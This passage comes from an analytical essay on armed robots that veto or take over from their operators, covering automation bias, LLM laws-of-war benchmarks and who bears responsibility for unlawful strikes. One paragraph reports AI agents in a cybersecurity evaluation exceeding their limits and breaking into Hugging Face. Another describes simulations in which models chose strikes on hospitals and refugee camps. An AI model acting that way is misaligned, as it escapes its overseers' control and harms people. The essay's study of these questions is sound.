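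| The operator knows about the transfer and can stop it | Yes, if conscious | Lion Air's crew didn't know | He knows but can't stop it | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

Blocking a shot comes closest to Auto GCAS. The robot can wait until the operator pulls the trigger, intervene only for a moment and leave him in control of everything except that shot. The biggest difference is that the operator may want what the robot prevents. A pilot's override is harmless because he doesn't want to crash, but an operator who wants revenge would use his override to take the shot the robot should stop. Auto GCAS is therefore much better support for a veto on accidental shots than for a veto on deliberate crimes. To stop deliberate crimes, designers would have to give the override to someone other than the operator, and they can't assume that the operator will accept the veto as gratefully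 as a rescued pilot would.

If the robot takes control and then fires, the takeover fails most of the conditions, and better sensors would help with only some of them. Sensors might establish whether a man is carrying a rifle, but they couldn't make the shot reversible or return control to the operator in time to save the man if the robot was wrong.

The hardest case for this conclusion is a ship whose crew have all collapsed as a missile approaches. A defensive gun that took over and fired would be doing what the crew wanted, could measure the missile's path by radar, and would have no time to ask anyone. It would meet nearly as many conditions as Auto GCAS, even though it fires a weapon. But its target is a missile, and the missile's path is the only information it needs. If it fired on an airliner by mistake, it would kill people nobody had chosen to attack, as Patriot batteries did when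 they shot down the airmen in Iraq. The case therefore supports letting a machine take over to intercept an object where little else could be mistaken for it, but not to shoot a person, because his right to be spared may depend on his reasons for acting, such as why he is kneeling beside a road.

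## Whether shared authority reduces violations of the laws of war

A robot that blocks a shot and leaves its operator in control avoids most of the dangers of a takeover, but it won't necessarily reduce deaths from unlawful attacks. The direct test is to count violations by operators with and without such a robot. No published study appears to have done this, even in simulation.

### The experiment planned in 2012

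Gros and colleagues came closest to testing whether shared authority reduces violations of the laws of war. They designed two simulated battlefield scenarios to test whether the operator and robot together would respect distinction and proportionality. The experimenters would induce the operator to act immorally, and they expected the robot to take over.

A search that included Florian Gros's later work found no results from the experiment. It may never have taken place, or its results may be in a report that isn't public.

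Even a successful run wouldn't have shown whether shared authority reduces violations, because the software couldn't observe the operator and relied on evaluations written in advance. If the experimenters had already marked an attack on the rock-throwers as wrong, the robot would have stopped it only because of that marking. The experiment could have shown how people react when a robot correctly takes over, but not how often a robot would be correct. Gros and colleagues also don't mention a comparison group of operators working without the robot's check, which they would have needed to measure how many violations the check prevented.

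A later French project, ETHICAA, aimed to manage ethical conflicts between a human operator and an artificial agent flying an uncrewed aircraft together, according to *CONTINT*, the project page of the French research agency ANR. Institut Henri Fayol, a French research institute, notes that such a conflict may end with one agent taking over authority from the others. In the closest experiment with results, Collart and colleagues had people choose a crash site for a damaged aircraft. No participant was about to break the laws of war, so the experiment did not test whether the machine could prevent a violation.

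The remaining evidence covers separate parts of the problem. Arkin's demonstrations of the ethical governor did not include a human operator, the surveys of soldiers in Iraq did not cover robots, and the experiments on contested control involved a flat battery rather than a weapon. A simple model can show how the parts fit together and which matter most.

### A model of two checks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose operators request 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are unlawful. Without a robot veto, all 20 go ahead. Suppose instead that the robot has a veto that stops 80 percent of unlawful strikes and wrongly stops 3 percent of lawful ones. Only 4 unlawful strikes go ahead, but the robot also blocks about 29 lawful ones.

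The veto prevents far fewer violations if the robot fails in the same cases as the operator. Smoke that makes a shovel look like a rifle to the operator may also mislead the software. If the veto therefore stops only 30 percent of 20 unlawful strikes, 14 go ahead. Operators may also become careless because they expect the robot to catch their mistakes. If they make 60 unlawful requests instead of 20, 42 get through, more than twice as many as with no veto.

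| Situation | Unlawful requests | Share stopped | Unlawful strikes carried out | Lawful strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Robot catches most unlawful requests | 20 | 80% | 4 | 29 |
| Robot fails on the same hard cases | 20 | 30% | 14 | 29 |
| Same, and operators grow careless | 60 | 30% | 42 | 28 |
| Operators grow careless, but the robot catches most unlawful requests | 60 | 80% | 12 | 28 |

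If operators make U unlawful requests and the robot's veto stops a share s of them, U × (1 − s) go ahead. The veto therefore reduces violations only if unlawful requests grow by a factor of less than 1/(1 − s). If the veto stops 80 percent of them, requests would have to increase fivefold, from 20 to 100, to cancel the benefit. If it stops 30 percent, an increase from 20 to 29 is enough.

How much the operator's and the robot's errors overlap probably depends on why the operator's request to attack is unlawful. A blurred image may lead both to misidentify a target, but when an operator wants revenge, both may have a clear view of the scene. The robot's veto could therefore be better at stopping deliberate crimes than honest mistakes, at least until the operator learns which false description of a target the software will accept.

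The model doesn't account for the possibility that a determined operator might respond to a blocked strike by calling in artillery. If he did so for half of the 16 unlawful strikes that the better veto stops, 12 unlawful strikes would still take place, but the robot's records would include only 4. The model also counts every unlawful strike equally, so a veto that stopped 19 shots at single people but missed one bomb on a full hospital would score very well.

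Wrongly blocked strikes can also change the result. In the better case, the robot blocks 16 unlawful strikes and 29 lawful ones, so nearly two thirds of its vetoes are wrong. Operators would notice and would press for an override or stop taking refusals seriously.

A robot that can also take over and fire adds its own violations. If it started 100 attacks on its own and 5 were unlawful, the total in the better case would rise from 4 to 9. A robot that can only veto attacks can't add violations except by changing how people behave.

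### How well machines judge an attack

Much of the recent evidence on machines and the laws of war comes from studies of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. These models can read a description of an attack and apply a rule to it, as a system that vetoed disproportionate attacks would have to do, though they are very different from the software that keeps a drone pointed at a vehicle.

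Language models usually refuse requests that are openly criminal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that explicitly asked for violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 percent. But an operator is more likely to order a robot to engage a hostile at a culvert than to say he wants to kill civilians, and whether that order is lawful depends on facts it doesn't include.

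*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It asked nine models what to do in 136 battlefield scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected buildings and military targets beside civilian ones. Three military law experts prepared checklists for scoring the answers. The compliance score is the share of decisions involving a legal constraint in which the model's recommendation was lawful. The identification score is the share of applicable constraints that the model mentioned. The table gives rounded results for six of the nine models.

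| Model | Scenarios refused | Constraints identified | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18% | 84% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 83% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 1% | 30% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 2% | 25% | 31% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent. The larger commercial models mostly made subtle errors of proportionality, while the small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

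Refusals were a poor guide to legality. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any set in the former Soviet Union, which Li and colleagues considered equally violent. A robot that refused on this basis would respond more to an order's subject than to its effects.

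For a veto, the identification score is probably more useful than the compliance score, because software can't block an attack under a rule it hasn't identified. If a veto caught unlawful requests at the same rate as the models identified constraints, the best model would fail to block about 2 of the 20 unlawful strikes in the invented example, and the worst about 15.

The comparison favors the machines because they were given written descriptions that already established who was present and what the buildings were. The test didn't require them to find a child in a camera feed, or to decide whether a man coming out of a trench was raising his hands to surrender or to throw something. Li and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 to apply the checklists, so these three models helped to mark their own answers. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a machine would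 stop a lawful attack, so it can't be used to estimate the 3 percent in the model of two checks.

The results for small models matter most for a robot that may lose its radio link, because a jammed robot can't reach the remote servers that run the large models. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, where they took about 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision. Compressing them to use less memory made them somewhat faster but much worse. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. Even when compressed, the small models finished within five seconds in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios. A robot that relied on present models of this kind would have its worst legal judgement when it was cut off from its commander and no other human could correct it.

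Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to notice a rule. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows that models can also choose a target whose description makes it clearly unlawful. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which one of three models directed six invented nations for 14 turns. The model picked each nation's actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on a "civilian hospital" and a "refugee camp". Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

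The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or mixed-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These are older models, and they were simulating governments at war, which is very different from checking an operator, but the result is a reason to keep the checking software separate from the software that plans the mission. The checker could receive each order separately, with the facts and the rules, and have no objective in the battle.

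A robot that restrains its operator must also stay within its own limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had gone beyond their limits in July and broken into the company Hugging Face. The case supports keeping a robot's veto narrow and fixed, but the agents were not weapons, so it doesn't show how an armed robot would behave.

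### How people respond to a machine's advice

The worst outcome in the model of two checks depends on operators becoming careless. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

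In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from what they thought was an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was right. Participants could keep or change their first answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Participants changed their answers more often in difficult rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

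Changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of who trusts it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimate that in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the others.

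The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI, while the level of testing made little difference to the comparison group. The cadets' result is encouraging for armies that want operators to trust a veto only as far as its tests justify. But the cadets had scored 77 percent in practice and the comparison group 52 percent, so the cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people learned about AI in that time.

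Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The figure is probably misleading, though it would be alarming for a veto if it were accurate. It seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them, because they counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

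Neither experiment tested whether operators treat the robot's silence as proof that a shot is lawful, which is the error that matters most for a robot with a veto. Kahn and colleagues distinguish such errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. The experiments couldn't detect errors of omission because participants had no chance to reconsider in rounds without advice. Participants also completed only ten rounds on a screen, with nobody's life at stake, so the experiments couldn't show the carelessness that can develop over months of working with a reliable machine.

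Reliability may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The better veto in the model might therefore make operators more careless, but it could still reduce violations overall because it would stop most of their additional mistakes. A veto would be most dangerous if it worked well in ordinary conditions, so that operators came to trust it, but failed in smoke or in a crowd.

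An army could try to prevent this by requiring the operator to state his target and his reason for attacking before the software responds, which would make him form his own judgement each time. The cadets and the public also answered before they saw any advice, so the experiments don't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the advice first.

### Two friendly aircraft and an airliner

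In 2003, the Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in separate accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They say an error by the automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to them.

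In these accidents, the machine identified the threat and people were supposed to catch its mistakes, which is the reverse of a robot that restrains its operator. But the accidents show how two checks can fail together when they rely on the same data. A veto based on the system's tracking and identification data would also have classified the aircraft as hostile and allowed the launch. To save the airmen, it would have needed separate information, such as a list of friendly flights in the area.

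Better training for individuals might not have been enough either, because a crew can make a fatal mistake by following army procedures that require it to trust the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about AI, and say that responsibility for such a failure would lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with a biased operator.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the reverse mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Aegis could only inform the crew. If it had been able to block the launch until someone resolved the contradiction, everyone on the airliner might have survived.

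This is probably the best historical case for a veto, since the machine was right and the humans, who had no wish to kill civilians, were wrong. A veto still might not have worked, because the crew thought they were under attack and would have had every reason to use an override if they had one. And a veto that stopped the same crew from firing at a real attacker could have led to the loss of their ship.

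### AI-generated targets in Gaza

In Gaza, people have reviewed machine-generated targets on a much larger scale. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel's military has used the systems Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

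The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own orders.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Based on a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept. They mention this only in a footnote and do not discuss the wider controversy.

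These accounts have different implications for a robot that restrains its operator. If +972 is right, the formal human check stopped very few strikes, and a second check made without the same haste might have prevented some unlawful ones. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main problem was the level of certainty that commanders required, rather than the individual reviewers. A robot whose veto used thresholds set by the same commanders would have allowed the same strikes. Such a veto can stop an operator from breaking his army's rules, but it doesn't prevent violations of the laws of war that those rules permit.

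Neither account compares the strikes with similar ones that analysts planned without the software, or gives a count of how many of the software's wrong recommendations analysts rejected. The evidence from Gaza therefore can't show how much a human check on a machine reduces violations, let alone a machine check on a human.

Software can also increase the number of strikes, which the model of two checks leaves out. Kahn and colleagues report that US units using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Suppose such software let an army request 5,000 strikes in the time it previously took to request 1,000, and 2 percent of the requested strikes were unlawful in both cases. A veto that stopped 80 percent of the unlawful strikes would leave 20, as many as before the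 army had the software or the veto.

### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would randomly assign trained drone or robot operators to work with no check, with a warning they could ignore, or with a machine that could veto their requests to fire. The trial would last weeks, because carelessness takes time to develop. Most of the simulated requests would be lawful and routine. A few scenarios would tempt a tired or angry operator to break the rules, and in a few others, wrongly blocking a shot would lead to simulated deaths.

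The software would have to work from camera images it hadn't seen before, without the prepared evaluations that Gros and colleagues planned to use. Military lawyers who didn't know which group an operator belonged to would judge each request. The researchers would record four things:

- how many unlawful attacks the operators requested
- how many of these went ahead
- how many lawful attacks the robot blocked
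- what the operators did after a refusal, including whether they used another weapon

Comparing the number of unlawful requests in each group would show whether the veto had made operators careless. Another group could work with a robot that takes over from the operator. For that group, researchers would have to count the attacks the robot prevented separately from those it started, because a single total could obscure killings that the robot alone had chosen.

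Unlawful requests are rare, so the trial would need to be large. It would need about 720 requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 unlawful strikes per 1,000 requests to 4, at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a fall from 20 to 14 would take about 7,300. Both figures assume that the requests are independent, but each operator would make many of them, so the real numbers would be higher. The experimenters could reduce the number of requests needed by making the temptations stronger, but the operators would then behave less like operators in an ordinary week.

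Inducing soldiers to commit atrocities, even simulated ones, is also ethically difficult. The researchers would have to hide the purpose of the trial and explain it afterwards to people who had learned something unpleasant about themselves. An operator who knows the villagers aren't real may shoot when he otherwise wouldn't, or behave well because he suspects someone is watching.

An army could avoid some of these problems by first running the software during real operations without letting it block attacks. The program would record which attacks it would have blocked, and lawyers would later review a sample of attacks, including some it would have allowed. The review would show how many unlawful attacks the software would catch and how many lawful ones it would stop, without putting any soldier at risk from a mistaken refusal. The test couldn't show whether a working veto makes operators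 careless, so the army would still need the randomised trial. It would also produce a written list of the army's own possible war crimes, which gives the army a strong reason to keep the results secret or not to run the test.

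## Who is responsible once authority has moved

An army that kept a list of its possible war crimes would also have to decide who is responsible for each one. If an operator chose the target and fired, the operator is the obvious person to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign if the robot had already taken control of the weapon, or if it could have blocked the shot and didn't.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

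In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. His example is an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

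He thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict or control what it does later. The commander accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft, as an officer does when she orders artillery fire that may land off target. But unlike a shell, the aircraft makes choices, and the more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish her for what it does.

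Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow points out that we would have to mourn such a machine as we would a human soldier if it were destroyed, so an army would gain little by sending it in place of a human.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible. He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because someone must be able to answer for each death in war. He considers this accountability the least respect an army owes its enemies, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

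Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to every armed robot. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, and that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for some time. A robot that can only veto shots therefore creates no responsibility gap, because a human orders every shot. A gap could arise if a robot takes over and then chooses whom to shoot. Even then, a robot that mistakes a bag of leaves for a bomb has made a classification error, not acted for reasons of its own, and people built, tested and approved the classifier.

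### The contract's rules on blame

Gros and colleagues separate causal responsibility, which a toaster has when it starts a fire, from moral responsibility, which they think no robot yet has. While the operator holds authority, they hold him responsible for any accident the robot causes. This is vicarious liability, the principle that whoever acts through another has acted himself. Once the robot holds authority, responsibility falls on whichever party violated the contract that also governs transfers of authority. A party that detects a coming accident and does nothing, for example when the other party is aiming at a civilian, is as responsible as the one that causes it. A court would try the human, and engineers would replace the robot's faulty software or hardware.

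Gros and colleagues defend repair by arguing that punishment is only one way to change or compensate for bad behaviour. Nobody beats a car that breaks down, because replacing the part works better. They don't mention another advantage of repair, that engineers can send the same fix to every robot of that model. But repair doesn't give the relatives anyone who accepts having wronged them, and it expresses no condemnation. It therefore doesn't answer the objection that The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls "no appropriate subject of punishment".

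Since a robot can't agree to the contract, the clauses only specify how it should behave. If the robot breaches a clause by shooting a civilian, investigators should ask who wrote the clause, who tested the robot against it and who let the army use the robot. The contract can help them find a responsible human, provided they look beyond the robot.

Sometimes nobody will have broken the contract. For example, a robot might follow every clause and still kill a farmer whom any careful soldier would have mistaken for a gunman. Under the rule, nobody is then to blame, which may be right, since a soldier who made the same honest mistake would probably not be a criminal. The army would still owe the farmer's family an explanation.

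The rule of equal blame has worse problems. It applies only to a party that detects the accident, so a robot that detects nothing is blameless, and a manufacturer could protect its product from blame by making it detect less. The rule also assigns the same blame to an operator who deliberately aims at a child and a machine that fails to stop him.

Equal blame dilutes the operator's share only if the total amount of blame is fixed. Hellström argues in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* that it needn't be, since an officer who gives an order remains responsible for it and the soldier who obeys may be responsible too. In practice, though, people do blame machines. Hellström cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21 percent of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds,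 people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked. A court might similarly be more lenient toward an operator whose robot was supposed to stop him. It would be safer to say that the robot that stayed silent malfunctioned, and to blame only people.

### Replies to Sparrow

The best reply to Sparrow is that a commander can be held responsible for deciding whether to send the robot, where, for how long and with which people nearby, without being responsible for the robot's own decision. If she knew or should have known that the risk to civilians was too high, it is fair to blame her even though she didn't choose the victim.

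A senior officer could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. The victims' relatives would then know who is responsible, and the arrangement would be less unfair to the officer because she agreed to it. But a junior officer whose superiors order her to sign hasn't really agreed, so the signature should come from someone with the power to cancel the deployment. Accepting responsibility would not by itself make the officer guilty of a crime.

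Designers can be held responsible for negligence, as Sparrow accepts. If a company knew that its software often missed people lying down and sold it without saying so, the ordinary idea of negligence is enough to blame the company. Hellström notes that blaming one programmer is harder when hundreds of people wrote the code. Gros and colleagues object that making a robot safe enough for a battlefield would take too long to be profitable, and that some errors would remain anyway. The remaining errors are a reason not to blame a careful manufacturer for every death, but a manufacturer can't excuse negligence by saying that safety costs too much.

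Hellström also suggests that a society could share responsibility for its robots, as it does for its roads. Traffic kills people, yet hardly anyone blames the officials who set the speed limits, because most people think the benefits are worth the deaths. The comparison is weak for a robot used abroad, because drivers and pedestrians benefit from the roads that endanger them, while villagers living near the robot may get nothing from it.

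### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders responsible for some crimes their forces commit. A commander is responsible if she had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also result from her failure to control her forces properly. The United States and Russia haven't joined the treaty, but command responsibility is also part of customary law.

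This standard is stricter than the one in the contract, because it holds a commander responsible even if she failed to notice what she should have noticed. A robot that reports its refusals would also make it easier to prove what she knew. If it alerts her that the operator has ordered fire on a crowd, and she leaves him at the controls, she can't later claim that she had no warning.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute is hard to apply when the robot itself kills after a takeover. It holds a commander responsible for her subordinates' crimes, and a robot can't commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent and the court tries only human beings. The commander could still be guilty of a crime herself if she used the robot intending to kill civilians. Carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime under the statute, though national military law may punish it, and her state may owe compensation.

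### A soldier's refusal and a machine's

Soldiers have their own duty not to carry out criminal orders. Under customary law, a soldier who commits a crime on orders is still responsible if he knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful, as shooting villagers who endanger nobody would be. According to Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while Germany also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose.

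Grimal and Pollard want future machines to refuse unlawful orders too, and think commanders may have to use such machines as part of their duty to take precautions. Their machine would go further than a soldier is allowed to. It would look for motives such as revenge or self-preservation and reject an order that showed one, even if the order complied with the laws of war. But an angry commander can order a lawful and necessary attack, and people could die if the machine refused it because of her anger.

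It makes no difference to the villagers whether a soldier or a robot refuses to shoot. But the soldier has to understand the order, may face punishment for refusing and can stand trial for obeying. None of this is true of the robot, whose veto is more like a safety catch. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that some scholars think disobedience requires agency and nuanced reasoning. The duty to refuse therefore stays with the operator. If he passes on his commander's order to shoot the crowd and counts on the robot to block it, he has still failed to refuse.

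In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel argues that a person whom a machine stops from breaking the law has lost the ability to choose to follow it, so his conduct is neither compliance nor noncompliance but "some third thing". This describes an operator who has stopped thinking about the law because the software does it for him, but it is too generous to one who orders fire on a crowd of villagers. The Rome Statute also covers attempted crimes, including those that fail because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions, and the machine's veto doesn't change what the operator tried to do.

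### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human likewise protects the system and its designers.

An operator who approves a machine's targets all day may begin to do so reflexively, even though his name is on every approval. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation's remark that an operator who only reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

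Authority sharing can also return control to the operator too late for him to prevent an accident. Suppose a robot takes over, drives towards a crowd and hands back the controls two seconds before it hits someone. Under the rule proposed by Gros and colleagues, the operator is responsible for the accident because he holds authority again. A fairer rule would make him responsible only once he has had time to understand the situation and act.

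### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a human contributes to a system's decisions. They compare how uncertain the outcome is before and after we learn what the machine observed and concluded. Whatever uncertainty remains must come from the human. For a weapon that classifies possible targets and leaves the final decision to an operator, the formula is:

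Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon attacks, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the attack once we know the classification. The score is 1 if knowing the classification doesn't help us predict what the operator will do, and 0 if it lets us predict this with certainty.

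Suppose an operator and a machine assess 100 people, with these invented results:

| Machine's classification | Operator fires | Operator holds fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not a target | 2 | 78 | 80 |

The operator fires at 20 of the 100, so the uncertainty in his decision, H(Z), is 0.72 bits. When the machine reports a target, he fires 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. When it reports no target, he fires 2.5 percent of the time, which leaves 0.17 bits. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.23 bits. By this measure, the operator contributed 0.23 / 0.72, or about 32 percent, of the outcome, even though he made every final decision.

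In Douer and Meyer's example, where 20 percent of the objects are targets, the human's share of responsibility falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as good as he is at telling targets from other objects. It makes no difference whether he must approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it. His share rises if he and the machine's designers value the outcomes very differently, because he then relies on the machine less. An operator who cares much less about civilian deaths than the designers did would therefore tend to have a larger share.

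Douer and Meyer's score is an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to assign blame for a single one. An operator who nearly always follows the machine has a low score, but if he ignores its warning once and shoots a child, he is fully to blame for that shot. An operator who checks every target and rightly agrees with a perfect machine gets a 0, and so does one who never looks. Douer and Meyer also assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and leave out time pressure.

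The measure is more useful before a weapon enters service. If the expected score is close to 0, the army shouldn't present the operator as the safeguard or plan to blame him when the weapon fails.

### An unlawful strike after the robot stayed silent

If the operator orders fire on the stone-throwers and the robot fails to block the shot as it should, the operator is responsible for the deaths, because he knew whom he was shooting at and why. The robot's failure to stop him does not excuse him.

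The robot's silence matters more if the operator made an honest mistake. He may have taken a rake for a rifle and relied on the robot, which had caught such errors before. If the army taught him to treat its silence as clearance, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever approved that training.

The robot's records should show why it did not veto the shot. If it never detected the person, investigators should look at the sensors and the people who tested them. If it detected the person but classed the shot as lawful, they should look at the people who wrote and approved the rules. If it recognised a violation and still did nothing, someone may have switched off the veto.

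### An unlawful strike after a human overrode the refusal

Responsibility is easiest to assign when the robot refuses to fire and explains which rule the shot would break, but two people authorise it anyway. A record like the one Arkin's responsibility advisor keeps would show that both had read the warning. They are responsible, and neither can claim that the machine misled them. Even if one is a subordinate under pressure from the other, he still has a duty to refuse.

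The warning is weaker evidence if the robot is often wrong. An operator who has seen it block dozens of lawful shots may sincerely believe that it has made another mistake. Investigators would then have to ask what he could see for himself, and whether he checked. The army would share responsibility if it had known about the false refusals and not fixed them, because it would have taught its operators to ignore the robot.

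### Soldiers killed after a false refusal

A robot escorting a patrol might mistake an enemy gunman for a civilian and not fire, and the gunman might then kill two soldiers. There may be no war crime, since enemy fighters can lawfully shoot at soldiers. The case also falls outside the responsibility gap Sparrow describes, because the robot killed nobody. The contract probably doesn't settle who is responsible either, unless the rules of engagement required the robot to fire.

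Responsibility depends on what the army knew about the risk. Someone decided how certain the robot had to be before it fired, and someone sent it to protect soldiers who may or may not have had another weapon at hand. These people were negligent if they hadn't measured how often the robot wrongly refused to fire. If they had tested it and had good reason to think it would prevent more deaths than it caused, the deaths it did cause may be nobody's fault.

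The operator is likely to be blamed for the robot's refusal. People will ask why he didn't override it, even if an override took two authorisations and he had four seconds to act. Douer and Meyer call this kind of position a double bind, in which a person has a duty but not the authority to carry it out.

### An unlawful strike after a takeover

Suppose an operator orders an armed robot to fire on a crowd, and the robot locks him out. The robot then shoots a man who is clearing a drain at a culvert because it has wrongly concluded that he is planting a bomb.

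The operator is responsible for the order he gave, which was probably an attempted crime. Under the contract he might also be responsible for the man's death, since his violation led to the takeover and Gros and colleagues hold a violator responsible for any accident that follows from his actions. That would go too far, because he didn't choose to shoot the man and by then couldn't have prevented it. If the takeover was a false alarm, he did nothing wrong.

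The commander is responsible if she saw what was about to happen and didn't use her abort switch. If the robot gave her no time to act, she answers at most for having sent it. The people who approved a robot that could take control from its operator and then fire also made a deliberate choice. They could foresee that it would sometimes misjudge a target, though not when or whom it would misjudge.

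Someone may therefore be to blame for the man's death, but perhaps nobody a court could convict of killing him. Sparrow's responsibility gap is most serious here, and an army can avoid it by letting the robot block the operator's shots but not fire any itself. If an army does let the robot fire, a senior officer should first accept responsibility in writing for whatever the robot does after a takeover, and the robot shouldn't be able to fire if no officer will sign.
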